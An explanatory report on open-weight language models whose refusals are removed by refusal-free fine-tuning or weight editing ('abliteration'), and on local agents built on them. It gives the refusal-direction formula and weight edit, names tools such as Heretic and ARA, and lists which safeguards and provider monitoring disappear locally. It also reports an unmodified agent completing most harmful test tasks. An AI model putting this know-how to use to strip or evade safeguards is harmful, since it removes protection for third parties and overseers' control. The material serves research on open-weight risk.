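# Open-Weight Models With Refusals Removed, and the Local Agents Built on Them

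## What is an unrestricted local agent, and which restrictions does it escape?

An unrestricted local agent is made by running an open-weight language model on one's own hardware, connecting it to tools such as a browser or a command line, and removing its trained tendency to decline harmful requests. A language model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, that its developer sets through training. The developers of the best-known models keep the weights on their own servers and let customers use the model through a website or a programming interface. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download the model, run it and alter it. Lermen, Dziemian and Pimpale (2024) built an early agent of this kind from a Meta model and called it an "unrestricted agent" in *Applying Refusal-Vector Ablation to Llama 3.1 70B Agents*. The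 word "unrestricted" is an overstatement, because the agent escapes only the restrictions that an AI company imposes through its service or the model's training, and several others remain.

### From download to working model

People often call these models open source, but Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that most releases leave out the training data and code. The weights alone are enough to run or alter a model. A company can publish a closed model's weights later, but it cannot take them back once they are released.

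File size largely decides who can run a model. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two open-weight models, one with 116.8 billion parameters and one with 20.9 billion. OpenAI prepared both for quantization, which means storing weights with fewer bits to save memory, usually with some loss of accuracy. Most of the weights take 4.25 bits each. The larger model takes up 60.8 GiB, compared with about 218 GiB at 16 bits per weight, and fits on a single 80 GB data-centre graphics processor. The smaller one runs on a machine with 16 GB of memory, which many laptops have.

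To use the file, a person needs a local runner. Ollama, a popular one, manages the downloaded models and the hardware, and relays prompts and answers (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026, *OllamaDrama*). It can also forward prompts to models in the cloud, so someone who uses Ollama may not be running a model locally. In that case, there is again an operator who can monitor use and cut off access.

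When people download an open-weight model, its refusals come with it. After the main training run, developers use refusal training to teach the model to decline requests that they judge harmful. In a common method, human evaluators rate the model's answers, and further training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models to refuse a wide range of content, to withstand jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals) and to rank instructions by who gave them. The results of this training are stored in the same weights as the model's knowledge of grammar and chemistry, so the refusals work on a laptop with no internet connection, but anyone who can edit the weights can also change the refusals.

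### One task through the agent loop

A model on its own only outputs text. An agent is a program that runs a model in a loop and turns some of its text into actions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, using a harmless task in which a user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README, the file that introduces the software.

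Codex first assembles a prompt containing the user's request, a list of available tools, a note on which files and network connections the agent may access, and the folder it is working in. The model responds with a tool call, a short structured text that names a tool (here the command line) and a command that prints the README. The model cannot run the command itself, so Codex runs it, adds the file's contents to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The model can then output another call, such as one that writes a diagram into the file, and Codex again runs it and returns the result. The loop stops when the model outputs a message to the user without a tool call. In Bolin's example, the message reports a new diagram of the client/server architecture. The user replies that the diagram is missing the bike shed, and the loop starts again with the entire history in the prompt.

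Local agents work the same way. Ollama's *Tool calling* documentation illustrates the loop with arithmetic tools, such as one that adds two numbers. The agent that Lermen and colleagues built was about as simple. It made one tool call per step, added the result to the history, and used a special tool to submit its final answer. Its other tools included web search, a text browser, a file system, and a simulated mailbox and cryptocurrency wallet.

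When the model runs on a provider's servers, every pass through the agent's loop sends data to those servers, including the contents of files the agent has opened and the commands it is about to run. The provider can inspect each step and stop the next one. If the model runs on the user's own machine, its developer receives none of this traffic.

### The layers around a hosted agent

Companies that host models use several safeguards because they expect any single one to fail sometimes. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) calls this defence in depth. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) shows how many layers a current product can have. It sets out the safeguards for a model that OpenAI rates as critical in cybersecurity.

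The first restriction is the refusal behavior trained into the model's weights. It sometimes fails even in hosted products. On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%.

The system prompt is the set of instructions that a provider places ahead of the conversation. Bolin explains that in Codex, OpenAI's server controls the system message, while the user's program supplies the tools and other instructions. OpenAI trains its models, including gpt-oss, to prioritize system instructions over those of developers and users when they conflict. A downloaded model keeps this training, but the person running it locally writes the system prompt, so their instructions there take priority.

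Classifiers are separate programs that scan for signs of misuse. Bengio and colleagues write that monitors can check the user's input and the model's internal computations, intermediate reasoning and output. A classifier works whether or not the model refuses, so a prompt that gets the model to comply may still be blocked.

Limits on tools and features determine what an agent can do once the model complies with a request. OpenAI initially reserved Astra's most advanced cybersecurity functions for a small group of testers. Some developers make users confirm an agent's plan before it acts. Codex has a sandbox that limits file and network access, though Bolin notes that it covers only the command-line tool that Codex provides, not tools that users add from elsewhere.

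Monitoring and account measures cover more than a single request. OpenAI checks for abuse both in real time and afterward, and its monitors can interrupt an agent mid-task. In ChatGPT and Codex, the user may then have to review the action, while through the programming interface the task stops. OpenAI gives accounts it rates as higher risk a model that refuses more, and as a last resort it can close an account.

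A host can also change the model it serves. After outside testers found that an April 2025 update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm, OpenAI restored the earlier version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this case with gpt-oss-120b, which had over 3 million downloads a month. OpenAI had no way to recall those copies.

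### What local running removes, and what it leaves

The table groups these layers by what happens to them when someone runs an open-weight model at home, first as its developer released it and then with its refusals removed.

| Restriction | Unmodified open model, run locally | Refusal-removed model, run locally |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals in the weights | **Remain** | Mostly gone |
| Provider's system prompt | Gone; the operator writes it | Gone |
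| Input and output classifiers | Gone, unless the operator adds them | Gone, unless the operator adds them |
| Product's limits on tools and features | Gone; the operator chooses the tools | Gone |
| Provider's monitoring | Gone | Gone |
| Rate limits and account bans | Gone | Gone |
| Updates and withdrawal by the provider | Gone for copies already downloaded | Gone for copies already downloaded |

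The two columns differ only in the top row. Running a model locally is enough to remove every restriction that belongs to the product, and removing refusals takes away the one that belongs to the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) concludes that once a copy leaves a developer's servers, the developer can no longer monitor it, limit its rate of use, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse or discontinue it. Casper and colleagues call external filters trivial to disable for anyone who has the model, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says the same in nearly the same words. Tse and colleagues write that safety training is the only mitigation that still applies after release.

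"Gone" here means that the developer can no longer impose the restriction. A hospital that runs an open model on its own servers can still add as many filters as any commercial service, and OpenAI tells businesses that some of them will need to do so to match the protections in its own products. The gpt-oss models also come with a usage policy that formally binds users after the download, but OpenAI can't enforce it by closing their accounts, since they don't need one to run the models.

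One complication for the top row is that a model that refuses harmful requests in conversation may not refuse them as an agent. Lermen and colleagues gave an unmodified Llama 3.1 70B 28 harmful tasks. The model refused all 28 when asked about them in a chat, but when it ran in a loop with tools, it completed 18 and refused only 7. This was a small test of a 2024 model, mostly in simulated environments, and developers have since trained models specifically for agent work, so the numbers should not be applied to current releases. The test does show that a local agent can do harmful work with unmodified weights.

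As Tse and colleagues observe, a skilled team can strip the refusals from an open-weight model once and publish the result, which ordinary users then download like any other model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards themselves, and the concern is with highly motivated malicious actors. This is true of the editing itself, but it is weak reassurance because ordinary users mostly need only to know that edited versions exist and want one.

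Criminals who use a private copy of an open-weight model may want to avoid logs, bans or fees, and the original model might not have refused their requests. Such a case is evidence about refusal removal only if the unmodified model would have declined the work.

### What still constrains such an agent

A model's limited ability still restricts it after its refusals are removed. The Singapore Consensus estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by several months. Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, as OpenAI did with hazardous biosecurity knowledge for gpt-oss. Tse and colleagues consider such filtering one of the most durable defences available, because nobody can reactivate a skill that the model never learned. But an agent with a search tool can look up what the training data left out, and Casper and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which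 one version of the filtering proved ineffective on gpt-oss.

A person's hardware limits which models they can run, and therefore how good their agent can be. At their highest reasoning setting, the larger gpt-oss model scored 67.8% on the retail part of τ-Bench, a test of tool use in customer service, and the one that fits in 16 GB of memory scored 54.8%. The gap is wider for the largest open models, which take substantial computing power and expertise to serve. Tse and colleagues expect misuse of those models to be concentrated among well-resourced actors. Long tasks also demand more of the hardware, because the prompt grows with every tool result. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (about 131,000 tokens, or word fragments, for gpt-oss), so an agent that makes hundreds of calls has to compress its history and may lose details it needs later.

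Permissions on the machine also limit an agent. It can read only the files, and use only the passwords and network connections, that its operator's system makes available. These limits mainly protect the operator from the agent's mistakes. They do little to protect third parties from an operator who means harm, because the operator sets the permissions and can widen them.

A target's defences do not depend on which model the attacker chose. A patched server stays patched, and a company that checks synthetic DNA orders against a list of dangerous sequences does so no matter who designed the order. Tse and colleagues count such measures as part of societal resilience and argue that a well-defended society can tolerate an open-weight release that a poorly defended one could not. Tests of agents often leave out these defences. In one task that Lermen and colleagues set, the agent had to bribe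 a senator by email, but the senator was simulated by a mailbox with a prepared reply.

The operator is still subject to the law. Fraud, extortion and breaking into computers are crimes whichever model is used and wherever it runs. But enforcement mostly comes after the harm and requires a suspect. With a hosted agent, the provider may hold an account name, payment details and a record of the session. Tse and colleagues note that the developer of an open-weight model cannot trace misuse back to its source. Investigators must therefore rely on whatever traces the agent left on the victim's systems and, if they find it, the operator's machine.

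## How are refusals removed from a model?

The two main ways to remove a model's refusals are training on example answers that contain no refusals and editing the weights of a finished chat model, a technique practitioners call abliteration. Training came first and grew out of how hobbyists and academics were building open chat models in 2023.

### Training on answers without refusals

The main training run produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. To turn it into a chat model, developers train it further on a large set of questions paired with answers. Eric Hartford explains in his 2023 essay *Uncensored Models* that open-source developers typically collected the answers by sending the questions to ChatGPT. ChatGPT declined some of them, and those refusals went into the training data. The new model learned from them when to refuse and how to word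 its refusals.

One of his examples comes from the data behind WizardLM, an open chat model. The user asks the model to imagine it is a spy and to hide the message "MEET ME TONIGHT" in the last letters of quotations about success. The recorded answer is a refusal to assist with espionage, so a model trained on this data learns to refuse a word puzzle.

Hartford deleted as many refusals and "biased answers" from the data as he could, then trained the same base model on the rest, following the original procedure closely. He released the results as WizardLM-Uncensored, in versions with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters. The base model, Meta's LLaMA, had never been trained to refuse requests, so he had no refusal training to undo.

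*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of such models in cybercrime, calls this de-aligned training. It distinguishes it from toxic training, in which a developer adds harmful examples to make the model better at producing malicious content. Unlike deleting refusals, adding harmful examples might give the model new knowledge of malware or chemistry.

### The case for uncensored models

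Hartford thinks a public chatbot should resist explaining how to make bombs or methamphetamine, and that OpenAI's choices about what to refuse suit general use fairly well. But he objects to everyone else's models inheriting those choices.

He gives four reasons. He writes that ChatGPT's answers reflect American culture and law and a liberal political bias, and that other countries, religions and parties should be able to have models that suit them. Refusals also get in the way of legitimate uses, such as writing a novel with murderers in it, erotic role-play, or satisfying curiosity about how a bomb works. A model on his own computer should do what he wants, as his toaster and his knife do. Finally, anyone who wants to build their own limits into a model needs to start with one that doesn't contain somebody else's.

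The points about culture and fiction are good arguments against badly aimed refusals like the one in the spy puzzle, but a model that refused more accurately would also address those points. The ownership argument is broader because it applies even to refusals that nearly everyone would endorse. Hartford accepts this and holds users responsible for what they do with the output, which leaves third parties to rely on the law and their own defences. His method is also less neutral than the word "uncensored" suggests, because the editor has to decide which answers count as biased and so replaces OpenAI's judgement with their own.

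The last argument, about building one's own limits, depends on somebody adding them. Hartford planned for users to do this with Dolphin, his next series, which began as an open version of Orca, a Microsoft project that trained a smaller model on answers from OpenAI's models. In *Dolphin*, he describes a dataset of about 1 million instructions answered by GPT-4 and 3.5 million answered by GPT-3.5. His team filtered out refusals, avoidance and bias so that users could add a "personalized alignment" on top, as a small file of extra weights. On the download page of an early version, Hartford warned that the model would comply even with unethical requests and advised users to add such a layer before offering it as a service, but nothing in the release forced them to do so.

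### The refusal direction

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) showed that refusals could be switched off without further training. The method relies on the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that represent each token as the model reads a request. Each list can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Each layer reads the list and adds its own result to it, and researchers call this running total the residual stream.

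The team studied 13 chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the activations between the end of the instruction and the start of the reply. They then averaged each group and subtracted one average from the other. The difference points from the typical harmless request to the typical harmful one, and dividing it by its own length gives the refusal direction, r:

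r = (mean_harmful − mean_harmless) / ‖mean_harmful − mean_harmless‖

They calculated a difference like this at many places in the network and kept the one that best controlled refusal on a separate set of prompts.

Arditi and colleagues tested whether the direction r causes refusal or only accompanies it. When they erased the part of the activations lying along r, the models answered many of the 100 harmful requests they had previously refused. When they added the difference to the activations, the models refused harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list three benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga might be dangerous.

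Erasing a direction while the model runs requires special software, but the same change can be made permanently in the weights. Let W be a matrix of weights whose output goes into the residual stream. The edited matrix is

W′ = W − r rᵀ W

Multiplying an output of W by rᵀ gives the size of its component along r, and the formula subtracts that component. Once every matrix that writes to the residual stream has this edit, the model can no longer write anything along r. This is mathematically equivalent to erasing the direction at every step, and the edited file runs like any other model.

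The edit requires harmful requests, but no harmful answers and no training. Arditi and colleagues put the computing cost at under $5 for a model with 70 billion parameters. For comparison, Hartford's estimate for training his 7-billion-parameter model was about 26 hours on four data-centre processors. Arditi's team argued that their method did not substantially change the risk of releasing open weights, since people could already remove refusals by fine-tuning, and earlier studies had found that even fine-tuning on benign data can weaken refusals. The team wrote this before tools such as Heretic automated the procedure for people who don't know how it works.

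### A worked example

Suppose a model's activations had only two numbers, with a mean of (4, 5) for harmful requests and (1, 1) for harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives r = (0.6, 0.8).

The harmful mean extends 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 5 = 6.4 units along r. Subtracting 6.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.84, 5.12) from (4, 5) leaves (0.16, −0.12). The harmless mean extends 1.4 units along r, and subtracting 1.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.84, 1.12) from (1, 1) also leaves (0.16, −0.12).

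| | Harmful mean | Harmless mean | Distance between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | (4, 5) | (1, 1) | 5 |
| After erasing r completely | (0.16, −0.12) | (0.16, −0.12) | 0 |
| After removing only the excess along r | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 0 |

The separation is gone, so later layers can't use these averages to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. But the edit also moved the harmless mean, by removing the 1.4 units it already had along r, although the aim was to leave harmless requests alone. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) identifies this as a weakness of the original method and notes that another way of modelling refusal handles the offset explicitly. The last row of the table illustrates this approach, with only the 5 extra units removed from the harmful mean and the harmless mean unchanged.

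A two-dimensional example exaggerates the damage, because removing one dimension leaves only one, while a real model still has thousands. The difference between harmful and harmless requests can also point in different directions at different layers. Since the edit removes the same direction at every layer, a real model may still separate the two kinds of request at some layers.

### Later variants

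Most of the later methods that Young reviews still use a single direction but try to damage the model less. Projected abliteration removes the part of that direction that lies along the harmless mean. A magnitude-preserving version restores the original row lengths in each edited matrix, because changing them alters the scale of the activations. Another variant adjusts the direction so that it doesn't overlap with directions linked to the model's abilities or writing style. The evidence for these refinements is thin, according to Young, and developers documented some of them mainly in blog posts.

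Other methods remove several directions, on the theory that a single difference between averages captures only the largest part of refusal. Arbitrary-Rank Ablation searches for a change to each selected matrix that moves the outputs for harmful requests towards those for harmless requests, while keeping the harmless outputs unchanged. It does not use a refusal direction, and its developer reports that it works on recent models where removing a direction often fails. Young tested that claim and found that whether it held depended on the models compared.

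Developers can also combine training with a direct edit to the weights. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) describes how Venice.ai, which sells access to both mainstream and uncensored models, commissioned Dolphin-Mistral-24B-Venice-Edition from the creator of the Dolphin series. The series had started with filtered data, but he made this model from Mistral-Small-24B with both specialised fine-tuning and orthogonalization, which is another name for the weight edit above.

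### Is there one refusal direction or several?

If a single direction controlled all refusal, one edit would remove it, and developers would know what to protect. Young warns that if refusal is more complicated, defences built around one direction may give a false sense of security.

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) argue that many different directions in a model's activations can control refusal. They searched for these directions in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models using an optimisation procedure rather than by comparing average activations. Adding more of a direction had to make refusal more likely, and erasing it had to make the model answer harmful requests while behaving normally on harmless ones. They found whole regions of these directions, which they call cones. A cone is built from a few perpendicular directions,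 and any mixture of them in non-negative amounts also controls refusal. They found cones with up to five dimensions in every model they tested, although in smaller models many directions in the larger cones worked poorly.

Perpendicular directions can still be parts of one mechanism. In the two-number example, erasing the first number leaves the second untouched, but a real network's later layers compute new values from whatever remains. Wollschläger and colleagues found that erasing one refusal direction weakened a perpendicular one in later layers. They therefore set a stricter test of independence, which requires that erasing either direction leave the other's strength unchanged at every layer. They trained directions to pass this test and found several that still controlled refusal. In Gemma 2 2B, erasing four or more of them together worked better than erasing the difference between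 averages.

A search for ways to switch refusal off might find some that the model never uses in practice. The researchers partly addressed this concern by optimising strings of text that suppressed one of the independent directions when added to a prompt. With these strings added, the model complied 36% of the time, so text in a prompt can affect that direction too. The researchers also acknowledge that they optimised all their directions towards the same target answers, which may have limited how distinct the mechanisms could be.

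Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, calculated separate directions for 11 categories of refusal, such as declining a request because it is dangerous, because it lacks a needed detail, or because it asks for something the model can't do. Most pairs of directions were only moderately similar, with cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Yet adding any of them had nearly the same effect, making the model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. The choice of direction mainly affected the wording of the refusal, for example whether the model cited a policy or asked for missing information.

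Erasing the safety direction had a less uniform effect. In tests by Joad and colleagues, safety refusals collapsed, but the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of requests in the categories unrelated to safety. Removing a direction calculated from all 11 categories suppressed refusal much more broadly. An abliterated model may therefore still reply that a question is incomplete or that it can't see a picture, and a test that counts such replies as refusals will understate how much of the safety training is gone.

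These findings conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Arditi and colleagues showed that removing one direction is enough to switch off many safety refusals, and later work shows that other directions can do it too. Young points out that a representation with several dimensions doesn't prove that several directions need to be removed. The original method has a harder problem, which is that the difference between the two averages reflects everything that distinguishes the two sets of prompts, including their topics. Young cites an experiment by Petrov in which matching the topics of the harmless prompts to those of the harmful ones left no working refusal direction.

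### Does an edited model still recognise harm?

Arditi and colleagues acknowledged that their direction might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal. If so, an edited model would answer a dangerous request because it no longer detected the danger, whereas a model that had lost only refusal could detect the danger and answer anyway.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found evidence for the second possibility in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They compared activations at the last word of the user's request with activations a few tokens later, after the formatting markers that come before the model's reply. Activations at the end of the request grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, even when the model then gave the wrong response. Activations after the markers grouped by whether the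 model would refuse. Leaving out the markers cut Llama 3's refusal rate on harmful requests from 96% to 58.9%.

To separate the harmfulness signal from the refusal signal, Zhao and colleagues took harmless requests, such as how to "kill the lights" in a room, and asked the model whether they could cause harm. The model normally answered no. It answered yes when its activations were pushed along the harmfulness direction. When they were pushed along the refusal direction, it still tended to answer no, so this change had not made it treat the requests as dangerous. Zhao and colleagues also found that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests barely changed its internal signal of harm, which suggests that training, like editing, can remove refusals without removing the model's recognition of harm.

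*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), a single-author preprint, also separates refusal from moral judgement. OLMo-3, an open model with published training checkpoints, developed the ability to represent moral content during its main training run and kept it through later training. The refusal mechanism mostly formed in that later training, with only a weak precursor in the base model. Erasing the refusal direction reduced refusals on the test set from 25% to zero but barely changed the model's moral judgement score (0.73 against 0.75).

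Reblitz-Richardson then swapped parts of OLMo-3's internal moral representation between matched pairs of requests. Swapping larger parts changed the model's moral judgements more, but the effect on refusal levelled off at about what a single harm signal produced. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that recognising harm and refusing are separate steps, and suggests that the refusal step uses little of the model's representation of right and wrong.

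That causal test covered 42 pairs of requests on one model, and the pattern did not hold for every model. In a smaller comparison, Llama 3.1's refusals drew on broad moral content, and the result for Qwen 2.5 was inconclusive. The smaller gpt-oss model, which writes out its reasoning before answering, responded to harm, but Reblitz-Richardson found that this reasoning could switch it from complying to refusing, or the reverse.

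## How completely does removal work, and what ability does it cost?

An edited model can answer a dangerous question and still get the answer wrong. Researchers therefore distinguish compliance, whether the model answers, from competence, whether the answer is correct and useful. Most figures for refusal-removed models measure compliance. Researchers give the model a list of harmful requests and count how many it still refuses. Competence is harder to measure because testing whether a nerve agent recipe works, for example, would be dangerous, so researchers mostly rely on ordinary tests of maths, coding and general knowledge.

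### How much refusal is left

In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) tested 20 modified models from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, and five unmodified ones on 50 unsafe prompts. The modified models complied with 80.0% of the prompts on average, counting partial answers, and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. The prompts covered subjects such as fraud, election disinformation and evading regulation. Sokhansanj wrote new ones with the help of another model, because people who uncensor models might have trained them on the standard test sets. GPT-5 graded the responses, and in a sample of 300, its judgement of whether the model had complied matched Sokhansanj's own in 99.7% of cases.

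Compliance with requests for harmful instructions, such as phishing scripts, rose from almost nothing to more than 75%, while it rose least for prompts that invited biased answers. Model size made no consistent difference to compliance, and a model with about 14 billion parameters ranked sixth, ahead of many larger ones. The most compliant model was a merge, made by combining the weights of several models.

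With only five unmodified models for comparison, these averages can't show how much each edit changed its model. Young edited ten models, five pairs of an older and a newer release, in Heretic with several methods and compared the results with the originals. For each method, Heretic tried 100 versions of the edit, and Young kept the one with the fewest refusals among those that shifted the model's output by less than a set limit. Young then gave each model 972 harmful requests that weren't used in the search, and WildGuard, a model that classifies responses, labeled the refusals.

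The table gives the percentage of those requests that each model refused. The first three methods remove directions. "Several directions" sorts the harmful requests into clusters and removes four directions instead of one. ARA (Arbitrary-Rank Ablation) does not rely on directions.

| Model | Unedited | Difference of averages | Magnitude-preserving | Several directions | ARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
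| Qwen2.5-32B (older) | 76.8 | 47.4 | **3.9** | 42.7 | 6.1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B (newer) | 89.9 | 74.3 | **14.0** | 38.0 | 40.4 |
| Gemma-2-27B (older) | 88.3 | 73.8 | 45.2 | 65.2 | **26.6** |
| Gemma-4-31B (newer) | 89.3 | 90.1 | 40.4 | 67.8 | **0.6** |
| OLMo-2-32B (older) | 83.2 | 33.5 | **3.6** | 27.3 | 13.3 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B (newer) | 84.1 | 68.3 | 65.0 | 41.7 | **10.8** |
| Mistral-Small-2409 (older) | 55.7 | 32.8 | 6.9 | **3.7** | 4.9 |
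| Mistral-Small-3.2 (newer) | 73.6 | 28.5 | **4.0** | 7.2 | 4.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (older) | 72.1 | 20.6 | 13.8 | 12.2 | **4.7** |
| Qwen3.5-4B (newer) | 88.5 | 54.6 | **18.0** | 21.9 | 18.9 |

For six of the ten models, the best method (in bold) left a refusal rate below 5%. No method was best for every model. On Gemma 4, removing the difference of averages had no effect on refusals, while ARA removed almost all of them. Someone who tried only the original method would have concluded that Gemma 4's refusals are hard to remove.

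### Are newer models harder to edit?

ARA's developer claims that direction-based methods often fail on recent models. Young tested this by comparing newer releases with their predecessors after refusal removal. Averaged across the direction-based methods, the newer model's refusal rate ranged from 1 percentage point lower to 37 points higher than its predecessor's. With ARA, the difference ranged from 26 points lower in the Gemma pair to 34 points higher in the larger Qwen pair.

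The newer Qwen models refused more before anyone edited them, which accounts for nearly all of the extra refusals that remained after the direction-based methods were applied. Gemma's small increase in remaining refusals came entirely from Young's set of 200 requests for malicious code. On the public test sets, the direction-based methods worked slightly better on the newer Gemma model than on the older one.

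The OLMo pair is the best evidence that refusals can be harder to remove from a newer model. The two models refused at nearly the same rate before editing, but direction-based methods left the newer one with a refusal rate 37 points higher than the older one's. ARA did not leave more refusal in the newer model, so only the direction-based methods were less effective on it.

Chance could explain many of the other differences. When Young repeated the search on the two smallest models with a different random seed, refusal changed by a median of 9.4 points and by as much as 25.2. The second run also erased the 14-point increase ARA had shown in that pair. Young ran each method only once on the eight larger models. If their results vary as much as those of the small ones, the OLMo increase is the only one that clearly exceeds the variation under both statistical models Young tried.

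A determined editor can also remove more refusals than the table shows. Young tested eight edited models published by others, and four of them refused less than Young's best version of the same model. The published edit of Qwen3.8-27B refused 1.4% of the requests, compared with 14.0% for Young's version, and the one of Olmo-3.1-32B refused 0.7%, compared with 10.8%. Their average scores on ability tests stayed within 1 point of the originals'. A direction-based search took a median of 18 minutes on one data-centre processor and an ARA search 81 minutes, so trying again takes little time.

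The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* also reports that people could modify all 21 open-weight models in a study to get past their safeguards. The university's researchers led the study with FAR.AI, a non-profit that studies AI security.

### Telling a refusal from an answer

All these percentages depend on how the researcher recognises a refusal. Heretic checks the first 100 tokens of a response for any of 33 phrases. An earlier study by the same author, *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025), used a similar list, with entries such as "sorry", "as an ai" and "illegal". A response that explains a crime in full and adds that it is illegal counts as a refusal, and one that avoids the question without using a listed phrase counts as compliance.

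Across the 42 edited models in the 2026 study, Heretic's phrase count and WildGuard gave almost the same average refusal rate. For individual models they differed by an average of 7 points, with the phrase count sometimes higher and sometimes lower. Their results also matched less often for edited models than for unedited ones. These mismatches matter when choosing a version with Heretic, because its search favors edits that avoid the phrases it counts.

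WildGuard can be wrong too. Young cites a study that compared automatic graders with human labels on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. WildGuard scored 0.61 and phrase matching scored 0.37. Nobody has checked WildGuard against human labels on edited models, and Young's study had no human graders, so its refusal rates are estimates from one imperfect automatic grader.

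A model that still refuses 4% of requests doesn't necessarily give useful help with the other 96%. Another classifier rated only about 75% of the non-refusals from the larger edited models as harmful. Across all 42 edited models, about two-thirds of the non-refusals stopped at the study's 512-token limit, so in those cases the classifiers rated incomplete answers.

### What the edit costs in ability

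Because the edit also affects harmless requests, researchers measure the damage by giving the original and the edited model the same tests. Young's 2025 comparison used three:

- MMLU asks questions from 57 academic subjects, so a lower score would suggest that the edit had damaged the model's knowledge or its ability to retrieve it.
- GSM8K consists of school-level maths problems that take several steps of arithmetic.
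- HellaSwag describes an everyday situation and asks the model to choose the most plausible continuation, which tests common sense.

The study covered four editing tools and 16 models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, but only a few of the models were tested for ability. GSM8K was the most sensitive of the three ability tests. Depending on the tool and the model, its score changed by between +1.51 and -18.81 points. The largest loss was 26.5% of the original score, a fall from about 71% to 52%. The gain is small enough to be noise, since each GSM8K score had a standard error of more than 1.2 points. Young attributes the sensitivity to the way a small disturbance early in a calculation can carry through to a wrong final answer.

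Large losses were not typical. Two tools make the edit in a single pass, without Heretic's search. Across three models, one lowered GSM8K scores by an average of 0.13 points and the other by 0.28.

The 2026 study tested newer models on harder material. It kept GSM8K and added MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU; IFEval, which checks whether a response follows precise instructions; and two programming tests, HumanEval and MBPP. Averaged over the five tests, the 42 edited models scored between 4.2 points lower and 0.9 points higher than their originals. Young treats differences of 1 or 2 points on a single test as noise. Most of the edits therefore did little harm to scores on these tests. However, Young switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, which many people would leave on for difficult work.

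### Why the usual measure of distortion can mislead

The limit that Young placed on each edit used KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities differs from another:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) log (P(i) / Q(i))

Here P(i) is the probability the original model gives token i as the first token of its response, and Q(i) is the edited model's probability for the same token. The sum runs over all possible tokens, and Heretic averages the result over 100 harmless prompts. If the edit changes nothing, the divergence is zero.

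Suppose the original model is equally likely to begin with "The" or "A", and the edited model begins with "The" 70% of the time and "A" 30% of the time. With natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.7) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.3), or about 0.087, which is just under Young's limit of 0.1.

Across 56 modified models, Young found no relationship between this number and the change in ability (correlation −0.03). One likely reason is that the first token is a poor guide to the rest of the response. A program can start normally and still fail because of one wrong symbol 200 tokens later.

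A second measure tracked the change in ability more closely. Young took the original model's complete answers to harmless prompts and calculated how much less probability the edited model assigned to each token. This drop had a correlation of −0.48 with the change in ability, so models with larger drops tended to lose more ability.

The worst loss of ability came from an attempt to make an edit more thorough. Gemma and OLMo models rescale the output of each edited matrix before adding it to the residual stream, which restores part of the erased direction. Young tried a version of the magnitude-preserving edit that corrects for this rescaling. On Gemma 4, it reduced refusal by a further 19.9 points, but the HumanEval score fell by 53 points and the average over the five tests fell by 21.4, even though the edit stayed within the limit on KL divergence.

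Gemma 4 does not need its refusals to write code. ARA removed nearly all of them, with an average loss of at most 4.2 points. The damage came from how the corrected edit changed the weights.

Sokhansanj goes further and concludes that removing safeguards doesn't require giving up capability. As evidence, only 0.6% of the modified models' responses were errors and 2.6% were nonsense, while the unmodified models produced no errors. These rates rule out severe damage, but the study didn't test whether fluent responses contained wrong calculations or code that doesn't run.

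### Willing models that still fail

A model may lack an ability the user wants because the edit removed it or because the original model never had it. Carleo, Liguori and colleagues (2026) studied the second case in *Willing but Unable* by asking code models of different sizes to insert security flaws into existing programs.

Carleo and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter model originally refused no more than 7% of the requests, so removing its refusals had almost no effect. It often understood the instruction but couldn't make the requested change. Refusal had been the obstacle for a 14-billion-parameter model, and the edit removed it. Carleo and colleagues describe willingness as a switch and capability as rising smoothly with size. This is compatible with Sokhansanj's finding that size made no difference, because Sokhansanj measured only willingness.

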